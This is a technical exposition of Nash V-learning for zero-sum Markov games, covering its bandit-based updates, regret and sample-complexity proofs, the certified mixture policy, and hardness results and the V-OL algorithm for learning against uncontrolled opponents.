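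### The update at each visit

For every state $s$ and step $h$, player 1 stores a value estimate $\overline V_h(s)$, a visit count $N_h(s)$, an average loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each of its own actions, and a policy $\mu_h(\cdot \mid s)$. The value estimates start at $H$, the counts and losses start at 0, and the policies start uniform. When play reaches $s$ at step $h$, player 1 does the following.

1. It draws an action $a$ from $\mu_h(\cdot \mid s)$, receives the reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$. It adds one to the visit count, which is now $t$.
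2. It updates the value estimate:
$$\overline V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{H,\ (1-\alpha_t)\,\overline V_h(s) + \alpha_t\left[r + \overline V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right]\right\}.$$
3. It estimates the loss of the action it took, and sets the estimate for every other action to 0:
$$\hat\ell(a) = \frac{H - r - \overline V_{h+1}(s')}{\mu_h(a \mid s) + \eta_t}.$$
4. It updates the average loss of every action $a'$:
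$$L_h(s,a') \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,L_h(s,a') + \alpha_t\,\hat\ell(a').$$
5. It sets the new policy so that $\mu_h(a' \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp\left(-\frac{\eta_t}{\alpha_t} L_h(s,a')\right)$.

The settings are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad \eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{At}}, \qquad \beta_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^4 A\,\iota}{t}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is the logarithm of $SAB$ times the total number of steps played, divided by the permitted probability of failure.

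The value update is the one from optimistic Q-learning without the action index. Q-learning sets the value of a state to its largest Q value, so it estimates what the best action would earn. But Nash V-learning has no Q values to maximise over, so $\overline V_h(s)$ averages what player 1 earned from $s$ with the actions it drew. The bonus therefore has to make up for player 1's bad choices as well as for random variation, so it contains a factor $\sqrt{A}$ that the Q-learning bonus lacks.

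The loss $H - r - \overline V_{h+1}(s')$ is small when the reward and the estimated value of the next state are high. The $\eta_t$ in the denominator is Neu's implicit exploration term. The average loss uses the same learning rate as the value estimate, so $L_h(s,a')$ equals $\sum_i \alpha_t^i \hat\ell_i(a')$, where $\alpha_t^i$ are the weights that optimistic Q-learning gives to past visits.

The policy in the last line is exponential weights, or equivalently FTRL with an entropy penalty. The multiplier $\eta_t/\alpha_t$ appears because $L_h$ is an average, whereas EXP3 uses a sum. It grows roughly as $\sqrt t$, so the same gap in average loss has a larger effect on the policy as visits accumulate. With $H = 2$ and $A = 2$, the multiplier is 0.59 at the first visit, 2.0 at the hundredth and 19.6 at the ten-thousandth. At the ten-thousandth visit, an action whose average loss is higher by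 0.1 gets about one-seventh of the other action's probability.

Player 2 runs a mirrored copy of the algorithm. Its value estimate $\underline V_h(s)$ starts at 0, and it subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. Its loss is $r + \underline V_{h+1}(s')$, and its settings contain $B$ in place of $A$.

The 2020 pseudocode has a small flaw that can produce a loss of $-1$, although the proof assumes losses between 0 and $H$. An unvisited state has the value estimate $H$ at every step, so a reward of 1 on the way there gives a loss of $H - 1 - H = -1$. Jin and colleagues fix this in their 2021 paper by starting and capping the estimate at $H+1-h$, the most a player can still earn from step $h$. They also apply the cap to a separate copy of the running average, so the average itself remains an exact weighted sum of past targets.

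### Two visits worked by hand

In an example with $H = 2$, two actions and the corrected cap, play reaches a state at step 1 for the first time. Player 1's policy there is uniform. Player 1 draws action 1, receives a reward of 0 and moves to a state whose value estimate is 1, the cap at step 2.

The loss is $2 - 0 - 1 = 1$. With $\eta_1 = \sqrt{\ln 2/2} = 0.589$, its estimate is $1/(0.5 + 0.589) = 0.919$. Without the term $\eta_1$ it would have been 2. Since $\alpha_1 = 1$, the average losses are 0.919 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the new probability of action 1 is

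$$\frac{e^{-0.589 \cdot 0.919}}{e^{-0.589 \cdot 0.919} + 1} = \frac{0.582}{1.582} = 0.368.$$

Suppose that on the second visit player 1 draws action 2, which now has probability 0.632. Player 1 receives a reward of 1/2 and again moves to a state with value estimate 1, so the loss is 1/2.

| | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_t$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $\eta_t$ | 0.589 | 0.416 |
| Action drawn, with its probability | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.632) |
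| Loss | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated loss | 0.919 | 0.477 |
| Average loss of action 1 | 0.919 | 0.25 · 0.919 = 0.230 |
| Average loss of action 2 | 0 | 0.75 · 0.477 = 0.358 |
| New probability of action 1 | 0.368 | 0.518 |

After two visits, player 1 slightly prefers action 1, even though the loss it saw for action 1 was twice the loss it saw for action 2. The loss for action 1 comes from the first visit, which has a weight of only 1/4. This weighting makes the policy noisier than plain EXP3, but the value estimate discounts the first visit by the same amount, and the proof depends on the two discounts being equal.

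The state's value estimate has not changed. With $c = \iota = 1$ the bonus is $\sqrt{32/t}$, which is 5.7 at the first visit and falls below 1 only after 32 visits, so the cap of 2 still applies.

### Why the losses count as adversarial

Let $k_i$ be the episode of the $i$-th visit to $s$ at step $h$. Before player 1 draws its action on that visit, the expected loss of action $a$ is

$$\ell_i(a) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu_h^{k_i}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[H - r_h(s,a,b) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s')\right],$$

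where $\nu_h^{k_i}$ and $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}$ are player 2's policy and player 1's value estimates at the start of that episode.

Player 2's policy changes because player 2 is learning too, as in any repeated matrix game.

The value estimates also change, even against an opponent that never learns. Suppose $H = 2$, an action always earns 0 and leads to the same next state, and the estimate for that state falls from 1 to 0.4 as its bonus shrinks. The action's loss rises from 1 to 1.6, although the game has not changed. A bandit algorithm that assumes each action has a fixed loss distribution would average the losses from both periods, and its guarantee would not apply.

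Both changes are easy to see in a version for players who learn the expected loss of every action, which removes the sampling. In *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022), player 1 then applies exponential weights to a weighted sum of past payoffs, and the payoff of action $a$ in round $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu_h^{i}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}^{i}(s') \,\right].$$

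The opponent's policy and the value estimate both depend on the round $i$. The adversarial guarantee covers these changes as long as each round's loss vector is fixed before the learner draws its action. This holds here because player 1 reads $\overline V_{h+1}(s')$ before the current episode updates it.

### The regret of one bandit

The value estimate weights the visits unequally, so the proof needs a bound on regret with the same weights:

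$$R_t = \max_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i \left( \sum_a \mu_h^{k_i}(a \mid s)\,\ell_i(a) - \sum_a \mu(a)\,\ell_i(a) \right).$$

Bai and colleagues could not find a reference that combined weights, a changing learning rate and a high-probability bound, so they proved one. They split the regret into three parts. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out smaller terms, these are:

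- the regret of exponential weights measured on the estimated losses, at most $\frac{\alpha_t \ln A}{\eta_t} + \frac{A}{2}\sum_i \alpha_t^i \eta_i$;
- the amount by which the estimates understate the learner's own loss, at most $A\sum_i \alpha_t^i \eta_i + \sqrt{2\iota \sum_i (\alpha_t^i)^2}$;
- the amount by which they overstate the loss of the best fixed choice, at most $\alpha_t\,\iota/\eta_t$, by Neu's argument.

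Two facts about the weights finish the calculation. The largest weight, $\alpha_t$, is at most $2H/t$, and $\sum_i \alpha_t^i/\sqrt{i}$ is at most $2/\sqrt t$. The term $\alpha_t \ln A/\eta_t$ is then at most $2H\sqrt{A \ln A/t}$, and the sums over $\eta_i$ are of order $\sqrt{A\ln A/t}$. Multiplying by $H$, the actual range of the losses, gives

$$R_t \le 10\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{A\,\iota}{t}}.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the range of the losses. The other appears because the latest visit has about $H$ times the weight it would have in a plain average, so a bandit tuned for plain averages incurs more regret from its most recent rounds. Including $H$ under the root in $\eta_t$ balances the terms better, and a 2021 analysis used this choice to reduce the sample bound by a factor of $H$.

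The constant is so large that, in the worked example, the bound falls below 2, the most any policy could earn, only after $800\,\iota$ visits to the state, or 8,000 if $\iota = 10$. A bonus of that size would keep the estimate at its cap until then. The theorem therefore shows how the number of episodes grows with the size of the game, but it is little help in estimating how many a particular small game would need. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper by Bai and colleagues contained no experiments, not even on a matrix game or a grid world.

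### Regret plus bonus gives optimism

Suppose play has visited $s$ at step $h$ in $t$ episodes before episode $k$. Apart from the cap, the value estimate at the start of episode $k$ is

$$\overline V_h^k(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i \left[ \beta_i + r_i + \overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s'_i) \right],$$

where $r_i$ and $s'_i$ are the reward and next state on the $i$-th visit. The proof compares this with what a best response could earn, working backwards from the last step.

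The weighted average of the sampled rewards and next-state values in the sum differs from its expectation by at most order $\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$. That expectation is the value player 1's own policies achieved, and the best fixed distribution over actions would have achieved exactly $R_t$ more. The sampled average therefore falls short of the best fixed distribution's value by at most the sampling error plus the regret $R_t$, and both are at most of order $H^2\sqrt{A\iota/t}$.

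The weighted average of the bonuses is at least $\beta_t$, since $\sum_i \alpha_t^i/\sqrt i \ge 1/\sqrt t$. With $c$ large enough it covers the whole shortfall, and

$$\overline V_h^k(s) \ \ge\ \max_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu,\ b \sim \nu_h^{k_i}} \left[ r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s') \right].$$

The bonus in Nash V-learning turns what player 1 earned into an upper bound on what player 1 could have earned by any fixed choice at that state, whereas the bonus in optimistic Q-learning covers only noise.

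The right-hand side describes a game against a particular opponent. That opponent picks one of the $t$ past visits with probability $\alpha_t^i$, plays the policy player 2 had on that visit, and then continues in a way that is worth at most $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s')$ to player 1. Define $\hat\nu_h^k$ as the policy that does this at step $h$ and continues from step $h+1$ with $\hat\nu_{h+1}^{k_i}$, a policy with the same structure, started from the episode just picked. If $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}$ is an upper bound on the best response to $\hat\nu_{h+1}^{k_i}$, then

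$$\overline V_h^k(s) \ \ge\ V_h^{\dagger,\,\hat\nu_h^k}(s),$$

where the right side is the most that player 1 can earn against $\hat\nu_h^k$. At the last step nothing follows, so the induction starts without any assumption.

The last inequality must hold even when player 1's best response uses memory. Player 2's action at step $h$ reveals something about which past visit it picked, and player 1 can use this in later steps. The proof therefore compares player 1 with a stronger player who learns the picked visit after step $h$. That player can earn at most the right-hand side of the earlier inequality, so player 1 can earn no more. The 2020 proof writes this step as an equality. In 2021, Jin and colleagues wrote out the argument for responses with memory and obtained the inequality, which is enough for the proof.

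It also follows that $\overline V_h^k(s)$ is at least the equilibrium value, but this weaker bound would not be sufficient, because with it alone the players could learn the value of the game but not how to play it. Bai and Jin had already pointed out in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a guarantee for policies requires estimates that also bound the best responses.

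This half of the argument holds however player 2 chose its policies. If player 2 runs its copy of the algorithm, the symmetric argument gives $\underline V_h^k(s) \le V_h^{\hat\mu_h^k,\,\dagger}(s)$, where the right side is player 1's value when it plays $\hat\mu_h^k$ against the reply that is worst for it.

### Closing the gap between the two estimates

Write $\delta_h^k$ for the difference $\overline V_h^k - \underline V_h^k$ at the state that play reaches at step $h$ of episode $k$. The two players visit the same states in the same episodes and average with the same weights, so the observed rewards cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. What remains is the gap at the next step plus both bonuses:

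$$\delta_h^k \le \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i\, \delta_{h+1}^{k_i} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(A+B)H^4\iota}{t}}\right),$$

and a gap of at most $H$ when the state is new.

Summing the gaps over all episodes works as in Q-learning, where the weights limit the sum's growth over the $H$ steps to a factor of $e$. First visits add a total of order $SH^2$, which does not grow with $K$.

The bonuses supply the rest. If play visits a state $n$ times, the terms $1/\sqrt{1} + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ add up to at most $2\sqrt n$. As in Q-learning, the total is largest when the $K$ visits spread evenly, here over $S$ states, and is then $2\sqrt{SK}$. Over $H$ steps the bonuses come to order $H \cdot \sqrt{H^4S(A+B)K\iota}$, and dividing by $K$ gives

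$$\frac{\delta_1^1 + \delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_1^K}{K} \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^6S(A+B)\,\iota}{K}}\right).$$

This is at most $\varepsilon$ once $K$ is of order $H^6S(A+B)\iota/\varepsilon^2$.

The action counts enter additively in Nash V-learning because each bandit has to try only its own player's actions, however many the opponent has. The algorithm spreads its visits over $S$ table entries, and its bonuses contain factors of $\sqrt A$ and $\sqrt B$. Optimistic Q-learning over joint actions has a bonus without $A$ or $B$, but it spreads its visits over $SAB$ entries.

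In a game with one state and one step, the analysis reduces to the earlier argument for zero-sum matrix games, and the gap between the estimates corresponds to the sum of the two players' regrets.

### The policy that comes out

After training, each player executes the policy specified in the proof, which the 2020 paper calls the player's certified policy. It works as follows.

1. Draw an episode $k$ uniformly from the $K$ training episodes.
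2. At each step $h$, look at the current state $s$ and find the $t$ visits that training had made to $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$.
3. Pick the $i$-th of those visits with probability $\alpha_t^i$, and let $k$ now stand for the episode of that visit.
4. Act according to the policy stored for $s$ and $h$ in that episode, then go to the next step with the new $k$.

Suppose that $H = 2$ and player 1 draws episode 900. The game begins in a fixed starting state, which training had visited in all 899 earlier episodes. Player 1 samples one of these episodes, with more weight on recent ones, and gets episode 640. It plays its step-1 policy from that episode, and the game moves to state $y$. Before episode 640, training had reached $y$ at step 2 in episodes 50, 210 and 600. With $H = 2$, these three episodes have weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and player 1 uses these as probabilities to choose which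 episode's step-2 policy to play. It ignores any visits to $y$ after episode 640.

Later visits to $y$ do not count because the update of the starting state's value in episode 640 used the estimate for $y$ at that time, which was an average over the three earlier visits. The policy retraces how the algorithm computed the bound on the policy's performance. Each pick leads to an earlier episode, so the policy is a nested mixture, $H$ levels deep.

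Averaging the bounds over the first draw gives the guarantee. The pair $(\hat\mu, \hat\nu)$ satisfies

$$V_1^{\dagger,\hat\nu}(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\mu,\dagger}(s_1) \le \varepsilon,$$

so the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The players can draw their episodes independently, because each bound concerns one player's mixture against any reply whatever. General-sum games will need a common draw.

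A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper by Bai and colleagues did not explain why this procedure was necessary or why a more natural policy would not work, and suspected that the latest policies would do better in practice. The proof does not cover any of the three simpler candidates that come to mind.

The last policy can be a poor choice because low regret over many visits doesn't limit how badly the policy from any single visit performs, as the players cycling through matching pennies showed.

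Another option is to draw one episode and replay its policies at every step. That mixture would be close to equilibrium if each player had low regret compared with the best policy for the whole episode. But the bandits control regret only at each state separately, and the same paper proves that low regret against an arbitrary opponent is computationally hard to achieve.

Averaging the policies at each state and playing the averages would break the link between what an opponent does at one step and what it does at the next. Suppose that player 1 collects no reward between states $x$ and $y$, and that player 2 decides at $x$ whether the game continues to $y$ or ends. On half of the visits to $x$, player 2 continues the game, and its play at $y$ holds player 1 to 0. On the other half, it ends the game, though its policy at $y$, which can also be reached from other states, would have given player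 1 a reward of 1. Player 1 receives 0 after every visit to $x$, so its estimate for $x$ approaches 0 as the bonus shrinks. Against the averaged policies, however, the game continues half the time and player 1 then receives 1/2 on average. Its expected reward from $x$ is therefore 1/4, and the estimate is no longer an upper bound.

The example relies on the value of $y$ moving both up and down. Jin and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the estimates can only fall, a suitably weighted average at each state does work for zero-sum games, but the players must tell each other when their estimates last changed.

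To use the nested mixture, the players must keep the policies of all $K$ episodes, which the same NeurIPS reviewer thought made the algorithm impractical. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, called the mixture "rather inconvenient to store and execute". Following the four steps above is still quick, because a player needs only one random pick per step. Writing the policy out in full as an ordinary mixture would be infeasible, because Foster and colleagues count $K^{KHS+1}$ component policies, one for each possible combination of picks. For 1,000 episodes, two steps and two states, that number has about 12,000 digits.

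### Nash Q-learning and the sample bounds of 2020

The same paper contains a second algorithm, Nash Q-learning, and comparing it with Nash V-learning shows the advantage of using bandits. Nash Q-learning keeps an upper and a lower Q value for every state, step and pair of actions. It updates both as in optimistic Q-learning, adding the bonus to the upper value and subtracting it from the lower. To be optimistic, player 1 should choose actions using the upper table and player 2 using the lower one. But then the two players' payoffs at a state no longer sum to zero, so they face a general-sum matrix game there.

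The earlier VI-ULCB algorithm (Bai and Jin) computed a Nash equilibrium of that matrix game at every state, which is PPAD-complete. Following an idea from Xie and colleagues, Nash Q-learning instead computes a CCE, using a linear program with $A+B$ constraints that can be solved quickly. A CCE suffices because the matrix game approaches a zero-sum game as the two tables approach each other, and in a zero-sum game the players' marginal strategies from any CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

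VI-ULCB is a form of value iteration that estimates the transition probabilities and then plans repeatedly in the estimated game, reusing every sample each time. Its value estimates therefore depend on the same samples as its transition estimates, so its bonus has to be larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Nash Q-learning and Nash V-learning use each sample only once, with a value estimate computed before that sample arrived. Their bounds grow with $S$, while the bound for VI-ULCB grows with $S^2$.

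The table gives the number of episodes needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last two columns show the factor in front of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for 100 states and 10 steps.

| Algorithm | Episodes | 5 actions each | 100 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB (2020) | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Nash Q-learning (2020) | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^8$ | $10^{11}$ |
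| Nash V-learning (2020) | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Nash-VI (2021) | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5 \times 10^6$ | $10^9$ |
| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ | $2 \times 10^7$ |

Nash V-learning has a better bound than Nash Q-learning when $AB/(A+B) > H$. If both players have the same number of actions, this means more than $2H$ actions each, or more than 20 in a game of 10 steps. $AB/(A+B)$ is always less than the smaller action count, so if player 2 has only 5 actions, Nash Q-learning has the better bound in the 10-step game however many actions player 1 has. Nash Q-learning therefore has the better bound for long games with few actions, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers thought it seemed worse in every respect and asked why the paper included it.

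Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Nash V-learning has a smaller sample complexity bound than VI-ULCB when $S \cdot AB/(A+B)$ exceeds $H^2$. With $H = 10$ steps and $A = B = 5$ actions, that means more than $S = 40$ states.

Nash V-learning was the first algorithm to match the lower bound in its dependence on $S$, $A$ and $B$. Its bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a game of 10 steps. Nash-VI, which Liu and colleagues introduced the following year, removed the excess in $H$ with a sharper analysis of value iteration, but kept the product $AB$. With equal action counts and 10 steps, Nash V-learning has a better bound than Nash-VI only if each player has more than 2,000 actions. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs the same number of episodes as Nash-VI but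 less memory, and still lists Nash V-learning as the algorithm with the optimal dependence on $S$, $A$ and $B$.

Nash Q-learning and Nash-VI draw both players' actions from a joint distribution, so something has to coordinate the players throughout training and record their actions. A player running Nash V-learning needs only its own action, the reward and the next state, a practical difference that episode counts don't reflect.

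## Playing against an opponent the learner does not control (from 2020)

The guarantee for Nash V-learning assumes that both players run the algorithm. But the update needs no information from the other player, so one player can also run it against an opponent that follows a different rule. The obvious measure of success is then external regret, which exponential weights keep low against any opponent in a matrix game.

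In Markov games, two results from 2020 rule this out. Bai and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm with low external regret would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues, studies the uninformed setting, in which the learner sees neither the opponent's actions nor its policies, and proves that the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in $H$, even with unlimited computing power. In this section, player 1 is the learner and has $A$ actions, and the opponent has $B$.

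### A game that computes parities

The intractable problem is learning parity with noise, in which the learner must find a secret set $T$ of positions in a string of $n$ bits. Each example is a random string $x$ with a label, which is 0 if $x$ has an even number of ones in the positions in $T$ and 1 if the number is odd. Each label is wrong with probability $\alpha < 1/2$. If every label were correct, linear algebra would find $T$ from little more than $n$ examples, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the noisy problem, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on its difficulty.

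Bai and colleagues turn this into a Markov game with $n+1$ steps, two states per step and two actions per player, all labelled 0 and 1. Play starts in state 0. The state flips when both players play 1, and otherwise stays the same. The paper's transition table has two entries swapped, but only the rule given here computes a parity. There is no reward until the last step, where the learner earns 1 if the opponent's action equals the state.

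Before each episode the opponent draws an example, then plays the bits of $x$ in the first $n$ steps and the label in the last. If the learner plays 1 at exactly the steps in some set $\hat T$, the final state is the parity of $x$ over $\hat T$. For $x = 101$ and $\hat T = \{1, 3\}$, the state flips twice and ends at 0. The learner earns 1 exactly when the final state matches the label. If $\hat T = T$, this happens with probability $1-\alpha$. The parity over any other set disagrees with the true one on exactly half of all strings, so it matches the label half the time. With $n = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner averages 0.9 per episode with one set out of about a million and 0.5 with any other.

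A learner whose external regret grows more slowly than $K$ must eventually earn close to 0.9 in most episodes, which requires predicting the labels. If it also ran in polynomial time, it would solve the parity problem. The problem is hard even though the opponent plays a fixed list of actions in each episode, which is a Markov policy, and ignores what the learner did before. It is just as hard if the learner sees the opponent's first $n$ actions before the episode starts. Bai and colleagues credit Goran Radanovic and colleagues with the first hardness result of this kind, in 2019.

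The learner can collect enough data in this game. If it plays 1 at every step, the state flips exactly when the opponent plays 1, so the learner can read off the whole string, and the final reward reveals the label. For $n = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, checking each of the million sets against 100 such episodes is enough to identify $T$ with a probability of more than 99.9%. The difficulty is the size of this search, because the number of sets doubles with every additional step.

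### A combination lock that gives no feedback

Tian and colleagues construct a game in which the states the learner sees also give no information about the right actions. The game has two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. In each episode the opponent secretly tosses a coin for every step to decide which of the two states is the good one. A secret combination $x_1, \dots, x_H$ of zeros and ones, fixed across episodes, determines the right action in the good state: $x_h$ if the good state is state 0, and $1 - x_h$ if it is state 1. The right action leads to the next good state. The wrong action leads to the next bad state, as does every action from a bad state. At the end the learner earns 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ in the good state and $1/2 - \varepsilon$ in the bad one.

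Because coin tosses decide which state is good, the learner sees each state half the time whatever it does, and it cannot tell whether it has already made a mistake. Only the noisy reward at the end carries any information. An episode therefore tests a single guess at the whole combination, and the problem is a bandit with $2^H$ actions. Half of all episodes start in the bad state, so the right combination earns 1/2 on average and every other one earns $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The best fixed policy only has to know the combination: it plays $x_h$ in state 0 and $1-x_h$ in state 1. With $\varepsilon$ set to the smaller of $\sqrt{2^H/K}$ and $1/4$, the standard lower bound for bandits gives an external regret of at least order

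$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\right\}.$$

For $H = 20$ there are 1,048,576 combinations. Ignoring the constant factor, regret grows in proportion to $K$ for about the first million episodes. After 100 million episodes it is about 10 million, or 0.1 per episode, and the average falls to 0.01 after about 10 billion. For $H = 40$, the average starts to fall only after about a trillion episodes.

The lock depends on the opponent's four actions. In the bad state, the opponent uses two actions that lead to a fixed next state whatever the learner does. In the good state, it uses the other two, which make the next state depend on the learner's action, in opposite ways. A learner that saw these actions would know at every step whether it was still on the right path, so it could work out the combination one step at a time, in about 40 episodes for $H = 20$.

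### Why self-play escapes

Both constructions depend on an opponent that changes the transitions from episode to episode. If the opponent could change only the rewards, low regret at each state would add up to low regret overall, as it does in policy optimisation. If the opponent kept to a single Markov policy, the learner would face an ordinary Markov decision process, for which efficient algorithms exist. In both constructions, the opponent's random bits at different steps together determine whether a sequence of actions succeeds, and the learner's estimates at a single state do not capture this dependence.

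The self-play guarantee still holds because it concerns a different opponent. When both players run Nash V-learning, neither draws secret strings. The guarantee also concerns the nested mixture of past policies, which picks a new past episode at each step. This matters even in the lock, where nearly all past visits to a state came after a wrong guess. The mixture therefore nearly always picks an action that the opponent played in a bad state, and no reply to the mixture earns much more than $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The value estimates of Nash V-learning need to exceed only this amount, whereas external regret compares the learner with the best reply to whole episodes, which is worth 1/2. Self-play does not guarantee low external regret either, and Foster and colleagues later showed that it is hard to reach even when all players learn.

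### A weaker benchmark

Tian and colleagues therefore measure the learner against the value $V_1^\star(s_1)$ of the game, the amount the learner can secure against the strongest opponent. Nash-value regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^{\star}(s_1) - V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1) \right),$$

where $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the policies that the learner and the opponent use in episode $k$. If $\mu^\star$ is the learner's equilibrium policy, then

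$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1)\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu^\star,\nu^k}(s_1)\ \ge\ K\, V_1^\star(s_1).$$

The left inequality holds because $\mu^\star$ is one of the policies in the maximum. The right one holds because $\mu^\star$ earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Subtracting what the learner earned from both ends shows that Nash-value regret is at most external regret.

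Nash-value regret can be much smaller than external regret. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second. A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A learner that always plays at random earns 1/2 per round on average, which is the value of the game, so it has no Nash-value regret. Always playing paper would have earned an average of 3/4 per round, so the learner's external regret is a quarter of the number of rounds.

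The two hard games become easy under this benchmark because their opponents do not play as harshly as they could. In the parity game, the opponent sees the final state and could always choose the action that does not match it, so the game's value is 0, while a learner that guesses earns 1/2 against the opponent it actually faces. In the lock, the opponent could always send the learner to the bad final state, so the game's value is $1/2 - \varepsilon$, which any wrong combination earns.

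### V-OL

V-OL, the algorithm of Tian and colleagues, is the learner's half of Nash V-learning with different settings. It does not have to return a policy, so it can discard old policies and store about $HSA$ numbers instead of about $KHSA$.

The new settings contain a number $G \ge 1$, which the designer chooses.

| | Nash V-learning | V-OL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $\alpha_t$ | $\frac{H+1}{H+t}$ | $\frac{GH+1}{GH+t}$ |
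| Bandit parameter $\eta_t$ | $\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{At}}$ | $\sqrt{\frac{GH \ln A}{At}}$ |
| Bonus $\beta_t$ | $c\sqrt{\frac{H^4A\iota}{t}}$ | $c\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\iota}{t}}$ |

A larger $G$ gives recent visits more weight. With $H = 10$, increasing $G$ from 1 to 10 raises the total weight of the latest 100 of 1,000 visits from 68% to more than 99.9%. The bonus has to grow with $G$ because an average over fewer visits is noisier. Even $G = 1$ differs from the original, since $\eta_t$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Tian and colleagues point out that this change alone saves a factor of $H$ in the self-play sample bound. Their pseudocode omits the cap on the value estimate, although the bandit bound requires losses between 0 and $H$ and the cap keeps them in that range.

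With high probability, the Nash-value regret of V-OL is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK\iota} + \frac{KH}{G} + H^2S.$$

Forgetting faster raises the first term and lowers the second. If $K \ge H^3SA$, the best choice is $G = \frac{1}{H}\left(\frac{K}{SA}\right)^{1/3}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is then

$$H^2 (SA)^{1/3} K^{2/3} + H^2S.$$

For fewer episodes, Tian and colleagues use $G = K^{1/3}$ and get a bound of $\sqrt{H^5SA}\,K^{2/3} + H^2S$. This was the first bound for the uninformed setting that grows more slowly than $K$.

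The bound does not depend on the number of the opponent's actions. A player with many opponents can therefore treat them as a single opponent whose actions are their joint actions, without changing the bound. The benchmark is then what the player could guarantee itself if all the others worked together against it, which is at most what it earns in any Nash equilibrium.

### Where the rate is lost

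Regret of order $K^{2/3}$ is worse than the $\sqrt K$ that exponential weights achieves in a matrix game. V-OL needs eight times as many episodes to halve its average regret, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt K$ bound.

The first half of the self-play proof also applies here because it holds against any opponent. It shows that, with high probability, the value estimate $V_h^k(s)$ is at least $V_h^\star(s)$. The Nash-value regret is therefore at most the sum over episodes of the gaps $\delta_1^k = V_1^k(s_1) - V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1)$.

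In self-play the rewards cancel when the proof subtracts the other player's lower estimate, but V-OL has no lower estimate to subtract. Its proof has to compare an average over past visits with the value of the policies in the current episode, and the two count rewards differently. Summed over all later averages, each past visit has a total weight of $1 + \frac{1}{GH}$, whereas its payoff enters the sum of actual values only once. Let $D_h$ be the sum of the gaps at step $h$ over all episodes, at the states that play reaches, and let $U_h$ be the sum of the true values of the current policies at the same states. Leaving out smaller terms, the proof shows that

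$$D_h \ \lesssim\ \left(1+\frac{1}{GH}\right) D_{h+1} + \sqrt{GH^3SAK\iota} + \frac{1}{GH}\, U_h.$$

The middle term comes from the bonuses. The last term is the excess weight multiplied by whole values, each of which can be as large as $H$. It is at most $K/G$ per step, or $KH/G$ in total. In self-play the excess weight multiplies only the gap between two estimates, and that gap shrinks as the players learn. With $G = 1$ this bound is $KH$, the largest reward the learner could have collected, so the proof would give no guarantee for V-OL with the old learning rate.

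If the opponent plays badly, the proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states. It bounds the distance between the learner's reward and the value estimates, which can stay well above the value of the game. If the opponent's mistakes at some step are worth a constant amount to the learner on every visit, the estimates at that step exceed the equilibrium value by at least that amount, and the bound keeps the learner's reward close to them.

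### What seeing the opponent's actions adds

If the learner sees the opponent's actions, the $K^{2/3}$ falls to $\sqrt K$. Tian and colleagues show this with Q-OL, an online version of Nash Q-learning. It keeps only the optimistic table, and at each state plays the equilibrium strategy of the matrix game formed by its Q values. Its Nash-value regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^5SABK} + H^2SAB.$$

Q-OL avoids the leftover term because each table entry refers to a fixed pair of actions. That pair has the same reward and transition probabilities on every visit, so the rewards again cancel in the proof's comparison of the estimate with the true value. The opponent can change how often play reaches an entry but not the entry's correct value.

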